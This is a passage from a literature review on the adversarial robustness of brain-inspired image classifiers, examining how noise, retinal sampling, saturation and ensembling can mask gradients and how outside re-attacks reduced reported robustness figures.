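No outside group appears to have published an AutoAttack evaluation or an adaptive attack on CNN-F or the Toulouse networks, so the 48.90% remains an upper bound on CNN-F's robust accuracy. The plain network's 42.31% is also an upper bound, but probably a much tighter one, because PGD used that network's exact gradient. CNN-F's true advantage is therefore likely to be smaller than 6.6 points and could be negative.

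AutoAttack alone might not be a sufficient test, because three of its four components need a gradient through the gates. A better attack would start from the perturbation that first-pass PGD finds, which already fools the deployed network on more than a third of the images it would otherwise classify correctly. It would then continue end to end, using several smooth approximations to the sign of the feedback. Another option is to ignore the logits and push the features $h$ towards those of an image from another class. The gradient for this attack is exact because the layers that compute $h$ have no gates, and everything the loop does afterwards depends on $h$.

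## Models of the retina and V1 with random noise

The best-known robustness gain from a brain-inspired design comes from a front end with no recurrent connections. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) placed a fixed, noisy model of V1 before three standard networks and trained the remaining layers as usual. The combined networks, called VOneNets, were much more accurate under white-box attack than the standard networks.

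The idea came from the finding that, across 30 ImageNet networks, those whose activity better predicted recordings from 102 macaque V1 neurons were also more accurate under very small attacks (r = 0.85). The correlation was weaker but still clear without the three adversarially trained networks (r = 0.73).

### How the V1 model works

The front end replaces a network's first block and has three stages. The first is a bank of *Gabor filters*, which are small patches of stripes that fade out towards their edges. They are a standard description of what V1 neurons respond to. Dapello and colleagues drew the filters' orientations, sizes and stripe widths at random from distributions measured in primates, and kept them fixed during training.

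In the second stage, half of the 512 channels act as *simple cells*, which set negative responses to zero. The other half act as *complex cells*, which combine two filters a quarter of a stripe cycle apart, so their response depends little on the stripes' exact position.

The third stage adds noise. Real neurons fire a different number of spikes each time they see the same image, and the variance of the count roughly equals its mean. The model imitates this with Gaussian noise:

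$$r_k = a_k + \sqrt{a_k}\,\eta_k, \qquad \eta_k \sim \mathcal N(0,1),$$

where $a_k$ is the response of unit $k$, scaled to match the number of spikes a V1 neuron fires in 25 milliseconds. The average response is 0.324 spikes, so the noise on a typical unit has a standard deviation of about 0.57, almost twice the signal. The noise stays on during both training and testing. A trained layer then compresses the 512 channels to the number that the rest of the network expects.

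### The attacks and the size of the gain

Dapello and colleagues attacked the network end to end with untargeted PGD and averaged the gradient over ten noise samples at every step. As above, they wrote the noise as a fixed random number multiplied by a function of the response, so the gradient could pass through it. They also checked that more PGD steps always made the attack stronger and that accuracy fell to zero as the budget grew.

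The attack budgets were small. The $\ell_\infty$ budgets ran from 1/1020 to 1/255, whereas the usual ImageNet budget is 4/255. The smallest is a quarter of one grey level, which would disappear if the attacker saved the image in an ordinary 8-bit file. The $\ell_2$ budgets ran from 0.15 to 0.6, whereas one of the paper's adversarially trained networks was trained with a budget of 3. The $\ell_1$ budgets, which limit the sum of the absolute pixel changes, ran from 40 to 160.

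The white-box scores that Li and colleagues quoted, 51.1% for VOneResNet-50 and 16.4% for ResNet-50, are averages over these attacks. The paper's headline gains, 18 points over ResNet-50 and 3.3 over the adversarially trained network, are in the combined score, which also counts common corruptions. The small attack budgets favour the V1 model over the adversarially trained network, which was trained with a budget four times the largest one in the $\ell_\infty$ test.

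### The result for the recurrent network

The three base networks were CORnet-S, AlexNet and ResNet-50. CORnet-S is a shallow recurrent network whose layers represent successive areas of the ventral visual pathway, and the other two are feedforward. The attacks with the largest budgets reduced all three to nearly chance accuracy, which is 0.1% on ImageNet. CORnet-S's recurrence therefore gave it almost no protection against a change of one grey level per pixel value.

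Adding the V1 front end raised the accuracy of all three networks under attack. Both versions of CORnet-S were recurrent, so its gain is evidence that the front end helps. The experiment didn't include CORnet-S without recurrence, so it can't show whether recurrence increases the gain from the front end.

### How much of the gain comes from noise

Dapello and colleagues removed or altered one part of the front end at a time and retrained the network. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the full VOneResNet-50.

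| Change to the front end | White-box attacks | Common corruptions | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |
| No complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| No fine-striped filters | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| No simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| No coarse-striped filters | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Filter properties drawn uniformly, not from V1 data | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |

Without noise, the network is about 20.5% accurate under attack, only four points above the plain ResNet-50. Removing the noise eliminates 88% of the gain over ResNet-50. Replacing the measured distributions of filter properties with uniform ones did not change white-box accuracy.

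Adding the same noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50 gave less than half of the improvement on the combined score, so noise alone is not enough either. One possible reason is that an ordinary first block can adapt its filters to the noise, for example by making several channels carry the same signal, while the Gabor filters are fixed.

These results weaken the argument based on the correlation. Dapello and colleagues themselves note that the front end predicts V1 recordings about equally well with and without noise, yet its robustness differs greatly between the two conditions.

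### Why noise both protects and misleads

Noise during training has a lasting effect on the later layers. Take a two-class problem in which the network's score $s$ is roughly linear in the V1 responses, and let $p$ be the predicted probability of one class. Averaged over the noise, the training loss is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[L] \approx L + \tfrac12\,p(1-p)\sum_k a_k\Big(\frac{\partial s}{\partial r_k}\Big)^2 .$$

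The extra term penalises a network whose score depends strongly on any V1 unit, so training with noise makes the score less sensitive to small changes, and this benefit should remain when the noise is off. When Dapello and colleagues switched the noise off during both the attack and the classification, the network kept more than half of its gain, which puts its accuracy above about 34%. PGD had an exact gradient in this test, so the result is the best evidence that much of VOneNet's advantage at these budgets is real.

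Noise at test time can also protect a network. Suppose Gaussian noise with a constant standard deviation $\sigma$ enters at one layer, and the network classifies an image correctly in a share $p$ of its runs. If an attack moves that layer's activity by a distance $\Delta$, the share of correct runs can't fall below

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Delta/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $p=0.9$, a shift of $0.25\sigma$ leaves at least 85% of runs correct, whatever the attacker does. A shift of $3\sigma$ could leave as few as 4%. VOneNet's noise varies with the response, so the formula doesn't apply to it exactly, but its protection should fade with the budget in a similar way.

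The distance $\Delta$ adds up over units. The V1 model has 512 channels on a 56×56 grid, or about 1.6 million units. If an attack changed each unit's response by 0.01 spikes, the change would be tiny compared with the noise on any single unit. But across all units, $\Delta$ would be about 22 standard deviations, and a later layer that pools many units could respond strongly to the change.

The same noise makes each gradient sample unreliable. If the variation between runs is five times the mean, as assumed earlier, ten samples give the right sign for 74% of pixels, and the attack has about 47% of its full strength. This estimate leaves out the averaging that PGD does across its steps. Dapello and colleagues' two checks show that the gradient was useful, but neither would reveal that ten samples were too few. Less than half of the gain vanishes when the test-time noise is off, and that part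 may therefore combine real protection with a weakened attack.

### Freezing the noise: R-Blur

Shah and Raj (2023) avoided this ambiguity in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*. Their front end, R-Blur, imitates the loss of detail and colour away from the centre of gaze. It adds Gaussian noise to the image, then blurs it and removes colour by an amount that grows with distance from a chosen fixation point. At test time, the network processes the image at five fixation points selected by a model of human gaze.

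During the attacks, R-Blur and the V1 front end tested for comparison each used the same fixed noise on every test image. This makes each network deterministic and gives the attacker an exact gradient. It also lets the attacker tailor the perturbation to that particular noise, so accuracy is, if anything, lower than it would be with fresh noise.

The R-Blur evaluation used Auto-PGD with 25 steps. In tests of 1 to 100 steps, the attack's success rate levelled off at 50 steps, where it was only 0.1 points higher than at 25. Treating R-Blur as the identity function on the backward pass made the attack weaker, which suggests that R-Blur's own gradient was useful. Averaging ten gradient samples made no difference, but this check means little if the noise was still frozen, because the ten gradients would then be identical.

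The table gives their results on ImageNet and Ecoset, a set of photographs in 565 everyday categories. The white-box columns average over $\ell_\infty$ budgets from 0.002 to 0.008 (about 0.5 to 2 grey levels) and over $\ell_2$ budgets up to 2. R-Warp is their name for an earlier retinal model.

| Network | Clean, ImageNet | Corruptions, ImageNet | White-box, ImageNet | White-box, Ecoset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
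| ResNet, ordinary training | 70.3% | 33.6% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| R-Warp | 67.7% | 32.5% | 2.2% | 4.5% |
| V1 front end | 68.7% | 35.8% | 11.9% | 16.1% |
| R-Blur | 60.5% | 39.0% | 17.2% | 23.8% |
| Adversarial training | 61.3% | 34.2% | 43.5% | 47.5% |

The V1 front end still helps, but its white-box accuracy on ImageNet is 11.9%, compared with 51.1% in the original paper. Larger attack budgets probably explain most of the difference, though the smaller network behind the front end and the frozen noise may also contribute. If white-box and corruption accuracy count equally, as in the original benchmark, the V1 front end goes from 3.3 points ahead of adversarial training to 15 points behind it. Its original lead therefore depended on very small attack budgets.

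R-Blur is more robust than the V1 front end but loses about ten points of clean accuracy on ImageNet. Adversarial training does better than R-Blur on both clean and attacked ImageNet images, but R-Blur does better on common corruptions. When Shah and Raj removed R-Blur's components one by one, the noise during training mattered most, as it does in VOneNet.

One gap in their evaluation is that they computed the fixation points on the unattacked images and kept them fixed, so the attacker could not shift the gaze to a less useful part of the image. A deployed system would choose its fixation points from the perturbed image.

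Shah and Raj also computed certified accuracy, which is rare in this literature. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used the formula above to prove, with at least 99.9% confidence, that no perturbation within a certain $\ell_2$ distance changes the majority answer. On 200 images from each dataset, the certified accuracies at distances of 0.5 and 1.0 were close to the accuracies under attack. However, the proof covers the majority vote over noisy copies, not the network that Auto-PGD attacked. A plain network trained with Gaussian noise did slightly better than R-Blur when the certification noise matched the training noise, but R-Blur did better when the certification noise was twice as strong, by more than ten points on ImageNet at a distance of about 1.0.

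### A recurrent network that looks several times

*Human Eyes Inspired Recurrent Neural Networks are More Robust Against Adversarial Noises* (Choi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) combines a retinal front end with recurrence. One part of the network views the whole image at low resolution and chooses where to look. Another samples the image densely around that point and sparsely further away, extracts features, and adds them to a recurrent memory. The network uses this memory to classify the image after every glance.

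They compared this retinal sampling with cropping one patch, or two patches at different scales, around each fixation point. They also included the sequential attention design of Zoran and colleagues and a feedforward network. None of the networks in the table had adversarial training. The attack was 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes, with each gradient averaged over 40 runs. The entries under each budget are attack success rates, so lower is better.

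| Network | Clean accuracy | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal sampling | 75.6% | 28.7% | 43.1% | 65.5% | 79.2% |
| Two crops | 81.2% | 51.0% | 71.5% | 90.9% | 96.7% |
| One crop | 75.1% | 64.4% | 82.1% | 94.1% | 97.9% |
| Sequential attention | 83.1% | 94.4% | 98.1% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Feedforward | 81.8% | 90.1% | 96.9% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

The sequential attention network is slightly easier to attack than the feedforward one, so its recurrence gives no protection without adversarial training. The three networks that move their gaze share the same recurrent design, and the large differences between them come from how they sample the image. Choi and colleagues explain that each shift of gaze distorts the retinal image differently, so a perturbation that works at one fixation point often fails at another. An attacker therefore has to spread the perturbation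 budget over all the fixation points. But a budget of only 0.02 (about 5/255) was enough for PGD to succeed on all 100 images in one test.

The attack may also have ignored part of the gradient. The retinal sampling is differentiable, but the network draws each fixation point at random from a map of probabilities, and ordinary backpropagation stops at a random draw. If $l$ is the sequence of fixation points and $p(l\mid x)$ its probability given the image, the full gradient is

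$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_l[L(x,l)] = \mathbb{E}_l\big[\nabla_x L(x,l) + L(x,l)\,\nabla_x\log p(l\mid x)\big].$$

The first term of the gradient covers what the network sees at each point, and the second covers where it looks. Averaging over runs, as is done for VOneNet's noise, gives only the first term because it assumes that the distribution of the random numbers does not depend on the image. Choi and colleagues do not say whether their attack included the second term. They trained the gaze with REINFORCE, which estimates gradients of the second type, so an attacker could use it too.

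They also suggest that the retinal network can correct itself given more glances, because the success rate of targeted attacks fell over 24 glances. But the attack covered only the first twelve, so the later glances were tested on perturbations computed for other fixation points, much as CNN-F's later iterations were tested on perturbations computed for its first pass. Even within the first twelve, the attack targeted the answers after all glances together, while the score came from the last one.

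Their SPSA test does little to rule out gradient masking. At 0.007, SPSA succeeded on 5.4% of images and PGD on 78.3%, so SPSA was too weak to find adversarial examples that PGD had missed.

### Other models of the retina

R-Warp comes from *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, by Reddy Vuyyuru, Banburski and colleagues (2020). It resamples the image so that pixels are densest at fixation points set in advance. The paper reported that this improved adversarial robustness. Using its published code, Shah and Raj measured white-box accuracy of only 2.2% on ImageNet and 4.5% on Ecoset, two to four points above an ordinary ResNet. Choi and colleagues found much greater robustness with a related kind of sampling, but their smallest attack budgets were the same size as Shah and Raj's weakest, and the attack Choi and colleagues used may have been incomplete.

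Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, extended the VOneNet approach to the stages before V1. Their front end models the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the retina and V1. It normalises local brightness and contrast and applies filters with an excitatory centre and an inhibitory surround. On small photographs with common corruptions, accuracy rose by 12.3% relative to the standard network, and by 18.5% when the V1 model followed the retinal one. The new front end has no noise of its own, and they list neural noise at each stage as future work. Since VOneNet lost nearly all its white-box advantage without noise, these gains are weak evidence of robustness to adversarial attacks.

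A more recent retinal front end shows how misleading a partial attack can be. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a grid of photoreceptors, one per pixel, that pass current to their neighbours through electrical connections called gap junctions. The simulation covers 300 milliseconds, and each cell's peak voltage becomes a pixel of the image that the classifier receives. In half-millisecond steps, the simulation is a recurrent network with fixed lateral connections and 600 time steps.

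When the attack's gradient did not pass through the grid, ResNet-50 with this front end kept 47.5% accuracy under PGD. Training on images with salt-and-pepper noise raised this to 83.1%, close to its accuracy without an attack. The same network scored 75.7% under FGSM, so the one-step attack reduced accuracy more than the iterative one. Another attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, needed more than ten times as many iterations as against the other defences.

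Yue and colleagues then differentiated through all 600 steps, and both FGSM and PGD succeeded. They concluded that the gap junctions probably mask the true gradient. They compared this to biology, where the cortex sends no signals back to the retina, but an attacker who has the weights can backpropagate through the whole model.

### Networks trained to match brain recordings

Another approach keeps the architecture and trains it to predict brain activity as well as labels. In *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models*, Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2024) did this with ResNet-50 and EEG recordings from ten people. Their best design raised accuracy under attack by an average of 8.0 points for $\ell_2$ PGD, 4.4 for $\ell_\infty$ PGD and 7.6 for a Carlini-Wagner attack. Networks that predicted the EEG better were also more robust, but shuffled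 or random EEG gave some of the same benefit, so part of the gain probably comes from the extra training task and not from information about vision. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that guiding networks with brain scans made them more robust. Random and shuffled signals did not reproduce this gain, and guidance from later visual areas helped more than guidance from V1. The more robust networks relied more on a band of medium-sized detail that people need to recognise objects, and the rank correlation between this reliance and the gain in robustness was 0.98. But networks trained directly to rely on that band were less robust to PGD than the baseline. Training networks to rely on coarse detail helped only a little, even though it changed what they relied on far more than the brain scans had.

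## Brain-inspired defences attacked again by outside researchers

Most robustness figures for brain-inspired networks come from the designers' own attacks. Outside researchers sometimes measure lower robustness, as Shah and Raj did for the retinal model R-Warp and the V1 front end. Outsiders have attacked two other biologically motivated defences more thoroughly, and in both cases most of the reported robustness disappeared.

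### Saturated networks

The first defence, proposed in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (Nayebi and Ganguli, 2017), was inspired by dendrites, the branched structures through which a neuron receives its input. An artificial unit sums hundreds of weighted inputs, so many tiny changes with the right signs can add up to a large one. According to the paper, switch-like currents in a real neuron limit the number of synapses that can sum linearly to between ten and a few hundred. Many parts of the dendritic tree are therefore far below or far above threshold, where a small disturbance should have little effect.

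Nayebi and Ganguli did not model dendrites. They trained ordinary networks with an additional penalty that pushes every unit onto the flat part of its nonlinearity:

$$\lambda\sum_{l}\sum_{i}\phi_c(h_i^l),$$

where $h_i^l$ is the summed input of unit $i$ in layer $l$, and $\phi_c$ measures how far that input is from the nearest point where the nonlinearity is flat. For the sigmoid $\sigma$, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, they used $\sigma(h)(1-\sigma(h))$, which is close to zero when the unit's output is near either end. They raised $\lambda$ gradually during training, because the networks did not train well otherwise.

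They tested the networks on MNIST with FGSM at a budget of 0.25. Each cell gives the accuracy on clean images and then under attack:

| Training | Fully connected, sigmoid | Fully connected, ReLU | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% / 0% | 98.1% / 0.41% | 99.35% / 5.62% |
| Adversarial (FGSM) | 92.27% / 81.71% | 92.29% / 91.04% | 99.32% / 83.83% |
| Saturated | 97.01% / 94.43% | 95.24% / 94.59% | 99.33% / 98.45% |

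The saturated networks also resisted iterative attacks. In one case, Nayebi and Ganguli ran a gradient-based optimiser for 30 million steps and could not get the network to classify a 3 as a 7, whereas an ordinary network was usually fooled within ten steps. They took this as evidence of robustness, but these attacks put no limit on the size of the change, and one of the warning signs of hidden gradients is that an unlimited attack fails.

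The following month, Brendel and Bethge (2017) explained the failure in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*. They trained their own fully connected networks with the same penalty and reproduced the result, and the sigmoid version had 96.6% accuracy under FGSM. More than 98% of the gradient's entries were exactly zero, and the others were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero, so FGSM returned the original image.

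The zero gradients came from rounding. If a unit's summed input is 40, its output is $1-4\times10^{-18}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1, so the derivative $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ becomes exactly 0. Dividing the input by four gives an output of 0.99995, almost the same as before, but a derivative of about $5\times10^{-5}$ instead of 0. Brendel and Bethge therefore computed the gradient on a copy of the network with a lower gain on its sigmoids and tested the resulting image on the original network. In the ReLU network, the rounding problem arose in the final conversion of logits to probabilities, so they scaled down the logits instead.

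| Saturated network | Clean | Ordinary FGSM | FGSM with stabilised gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

These results come from a single gradient step, and an iterative attack with the same correction would probably have lowered the ReLU figure further.

Saturation had made the gradient vanish without moving the decision boundary very far. An attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can change a unit's summed input by up to $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, where $w$ is the unit's weight vector. If the unit receives all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit through weights with an average absolute value of 1, and $\epsilon=0.25$, the maximum change is $0.25\times784=196$. A unit with a summed input of 40 is completely saturated in floating-point arithmetic, but the attacker can change that input by almost five times the amount needed to switch the unit off.

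Brendel and Bethge acknowledged that, without access to the original code, they could not be certain the same attack would succeed on the original networks. They also did not test a convolutional network, the type that scored highest in the original paper. They concluded that nobody had yet shown the robustness to be anything other than a numerical limitation.

Not every later account of the defence includes the correction. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, a survey from January 2018, covers both the defence and the comment. *Adversarial Examples*, a survey from October 2018, describes the defence as improving robustness to one-step and iterative attacks, but does not mention the comment in its description of the method.

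Rounding errors remain a problem for attackers. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) derives the scaling of the logits that minimises these errors, a more systematic version of what Brendel and Bethge did to the ReLU network. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, attacks with this scaling were stronger than attacks with the usual losses, including AutoAttack's difference of logits ratio loss.

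### What a successful re-attack proves

Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method does. A successful attack is also easy to check. Anyone can measure the distance between the perturbed image and the original and confirm that the classifier gets the perturbed image wrong, without understanding how the attacker found it.

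The proof applies only to the network the attacker used. A larger network of the same design, or the same network trained differently, might do better. Brendel and Bethge's results strictly apply only to their replicas, but the replicas reproduced the original behaviour closely enough that a different outcome on the originals would be surprising.

The lack of a published re-attack is weak evidence that a defence works. *Position* (2025) argues that machine-learning conferences have no robust process for correcting published mistakes, and proposes that they add a track for refutations and critiques. Someone who spends months breaking an obscure defence has few places to publish the result, so many defences may remain unbroken only because nobody has tried to break them.

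### A defence modelled on eye movements

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, made a much stronger claim than Nayebi and Ganguli, on harder images. They presented the work at a NeurIPS workshop on adversarial machine learning. Their network correctly classified about 72% of CIFAR-10 images and 48% of CIFAR-100 images under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training. The best adversarially trained networks at the time scored 73.71% and 42.67%.

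Human eyes never hold still. Tiny involuntary movements shift the image on the retina, and larger ones change which part of the scene falls on the retina's sharp centre, so the brain classifies a stream of slightly different views. The defence imitates this by making four copies of the image, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels per side, then randomly shifting each copy by up to three pixels, adding noise, and slightly changing the contrast and colour. The network, a feedforward ResNet, receives all four copies at once as 12 input channels, so it does not model the eye's movement over time.

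The second part of the defence uses the network's middle layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a linear classifier on the activity of each layer and found that an attack on the final layer's output barely affected most of the earlier layers. If the attack makes the final layer classify a dog as a car, the classifiers on the middle layers still classify it as a dog. They combine the layers' outputs with a rule called *CrossMax*, which subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits, then subtracts each class's highest remaining value across layers from that class's values, and finally takes the third-highest value for each class. This prevents one very confident layer from deciding the outcome alone. The best version combines three such networks.

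The finding about the middle layers is weaker support than it appears, because the attacker in those tests targeted one layer at a time and the other layers faced only a transferred perturbation. The tests show that the layers make different mistakes when only one is targeted, but an attacker who knows the design will try to fool all of them together.

CrossMax also makes the gradient less useful. Suppose three layers give a class the scores 1, 2 and 3, and the network reports the middle one. The gradient passes only through the layer that scored 2. Raising that score beyond 3 has no further effect, because the layer that scored 3 then supplies the middle value, so the attacker has to keep switching between layers. The attacker could avoid this by raising all three scores together, but the plain gradient doesn't point in that direction.

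Their own results gave some reason to doubt the headline accuracy. The CIFAR-10 figure came from 128 test images, so its sampling uncertainty is about eight percentage points either way. The same table lists lower accuracies after each of the two gradient attacks in the version of AutoAttack for randomised networks. For a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, the headline accuracy was 64.06%, but only 44.53% of images were still classified correctly after the attacks. The headline figure is probably higher because the attacked images were run through the network again with new noise. If so, many perturbations worked for one draw of the noise but failed for the next, which happens when the attack averages over too few draws.

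Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr attacked the defence in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024). They traced its apparent robustness to masked gradients caused by the randomness and the ensembling rule, and used standard adaptive techniques to get around both. At 8/255, in the corrected version of their paper, they report:

| Dataset | Before the adaptive attack | After the adaptive attack |
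|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62% | 11% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48% | 14% |

They used 100 test images, so the two final figures are uncertain by six or seven points. That uncertainty is small compared with the drops of 51 and 34 points.

### An error in the re-attack

The first version of the re-attack, from November 2024, reported accuracy near zero. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), Fort explains why that was too low. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, each starting from the previous round's perturbed image. The code limited the change in each round to 8/255 but did not check the total change from the original image. Fort measured maximum total changes of about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds the total could reach 160/255, more than half of a pixel's range. Both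 the first and the senior author acknowledged the mistake, and the corrected paper credits Fort with finding it.

The episode shows that attack code needs the same scrutiny as a defence. One line of code measuring the largest difference between the final image and the original would have been enough to catch the error.

Fort still disputes how weak the defence is. He argues that the re-attack used a demonstration version from a public notebook, and that a stronger version, built on all 54 layers of a ResNet-152, kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under his own adaptive attack with the correct limit. He calls the figure preliminary, and like any attack result it is an upper bound. If the true value is near 20%, Fort's own attack has cut the original 48% by more than half. The defence would still have some robustness without adversarial training, which is interesting, but only about half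 that of the best adversarially trained network.

Fort also argues that some of the successful attacks changed what people saw. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images, a house that the network classified as a road and a sea that it classified as a mountain, and most of the audience chose the network's label. If this were common, counting such images as failures would be unfair, because robust accuracy assumes that an attack doesn't change the correct label. But two selected examples, shown as tiny photographs with a short list of possible answers, are not enough to tell how common it is. Showing people a random sample of attacked images with no list of answers would settle the question.

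### How often published defences fail

Both cases fit a wider pattern. Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two used adversarial training. One kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031, and the other kept 15% at 0.015. Because the study covered every qualifying paper at the conference, not just suspicious ones, it is a reasonable guide to how much to trust untested claims from that period.

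Researchers then began to include adaptive attacks in their own papers. Tramèr and colleagues studied thirteen defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS whose designers had tried such attacks, and circumvented all of them. They chose the defences to illustrate different strategies, so the result doesn't measure how often defences fail across the field. It does show that a defence can still be broken after its designers have tested it with adaptive attacks. No single attack would have worked against all the defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

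These figures justify initial scepticism about brain-inspired networks, especially those tested only with FGSM or a few steps of PGD. Biological motivation gives no obvious reason to expect a better record, and several mechanisms that researchers copy from the brain, such as noise, hard thresholds, competition and repeated processing, hid gradients in other defences.

### Defences that compute for longer at test time

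Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) ran the closest general test of whether more inference steps protect a classifier, in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. They re-attacked nine defences that run an iterative procedure on each test image, either to clean it up (*purification*) or to adjust the network's activity. Recurrent networks that settle into an equilibrium or reduce a prediction error resemble these defences much more than BLT does.

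All results are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 except the feedback control result, which is for 2/255. The fourth column gives the accuracy of the same classifier without the additional computation.

| Added computation | Reported | Re-attacked | Classifier alone | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Robust classifier underneath** | | | | |
| Neural ODE layer | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Purification with added noise | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
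| Purification, hand-designed objective | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Purification, auxiliary network | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Purification with extra images | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| **Weak classifier underneath** | | | | |
| Feedback control of activity (2/255) | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Purification, self-supervised objective | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Purification, one gradient step | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
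| Purification, energy-based model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

Every reported figure was too high, by 5 to 13 points when the underlying classifier was already robust and by 29 to 52 points when it was not. In the five networks with an already robust classifier, the added computation made four slightly weaker and left the fifth unchanged. Most of the recurrent networks whose designers claim robustness without adversarial training resemble the group with non-robust classifiers, so the larger error is more relevant to them.

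The extra computation helped the weak classifiers a little, and in one case considerably. The energy-based model, which moves an image towards more probable images before classification, raised accuracy from zero to 33.7%. But it needed 176 times the computation, and an adversarially trained network does much better in a single pass.

Of the nine, the defence that controls activity is the most like a feedback network. At each layer it adds a correction to the activity, chosen by gradient descent so that a simple model of normal activity can reconstruct the result well. Predictive-coding networks such as the Toulouse group's also adjust activity to reduce a reconstruction error. This defence kept only 5.6% accuracy at a quarter of the usual perturbation budget, which casts doubt on the idea that reducing reconstruction error removes an adversarial perturbation.

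The neural ODE test shows that transferring AutoAttack perturbations from a recurrent network's feedforward part can overestimate the network's robustness. The original test computed the perturbations on the underlying classifier and applied them to the full network, which kept 60.9% accuracy when Croce and colleagues repeated the test. But AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails to fool the classifier, and the classifier was robust, so most of the "attacked" images were clean. AutoAttack also doesn't try to make a mistake more confident once it has found one. When Croce and colleagues instead used Auto-PGD to maximise the loss on every image and transferred those perturbations, accuracy fell to 52.2%, below the classifier's own 53.9%.

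### Whether a re-attack refutes the biology

A defender of these ideas can argue that breaking an artificial network is not evidence about the brain. Nayebi and Ganguli wrote that they took inspiration from dendrites without directly mimicking them, and their units still sum all their inputs linearly before saturating. Under their perturbation budget, the sum in a dendritic branch with ten inputs of weight 1 would shift by at most 2.5, compared with 196 for a unit with 784 such inputs. Brendel and Bethge's attack doesn't test a network built from such branches. The attack on Fort and Lakshminarayanan's network also doesn't show that eye movements are useless, because that network takes in all its views at once.

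The reply is correct, but the attacked network was the evidence that the mechanism produces robustness. Once the network fails, the mechanism is only a plausible idea. The dendrite calculation, for instance, can't replace that evidence, because it leaves out that a branch with few inputs also has less signal to keep it away from its threshold. People's resistance to these perturbations can't replace it either, since that resistance could come from any of the many ways brains differ from convolutional networks.

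A re-attack does count against a mechanism when the attacked network really contains it. Nayebi and Ganguli had a second explanation for their result, which did not depend on saturation. Their networks had heavy-tailed weights, with a few large values and many near zero, as synapses in the brain do. For a linear classifier with two perpendicular class prototypes $w_1$ and $w_2$, they showed that the smallest budget that can fool it on the image $w_1$ is

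$$\epsilon_{\min}=\frac{\|w_1\|_2^2}{\|w_2-w_1\|_1}.$$

Heavy tails make the denominator smaller, so the attacker needs a budget almost 40% larger for randomly drawn weights and up to 300% larger for weights drawn from the saturated networks. This argument doesn't use gradients, so rounding errors can't undermine it. But Brendel and Bethge checked that their replicas had similarly heavy-tailed weights, and one step of a working attack still reduced accuracy to 1.7% and 8.4%. Any protection from the weights was too small to matter at this budget. The formula also assumes an image that matches its class prototype perfectly, and real digits lie closer to the boundary. The white-box attack on LCANets is similar evidence against lateral inhibition, because the inhibition was working during the attack.

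A mechanism can survive a re-attack if someone rebuilds it without the original flaw and tests it again. *And/or trade-off in artificial neurons* (2021) takes this route with saturation. It accepts that restoring the gradients was enough to break the original defence, and proposes a way to keep units away from their sensitive range without driving the gradients to zero. Designers who do this have to accept that the new version may fail too. If they blame every failure on an imperfect imitation of the brain, no attack could count against the mechanism, and a successful defence would be equally weak evidence for it.
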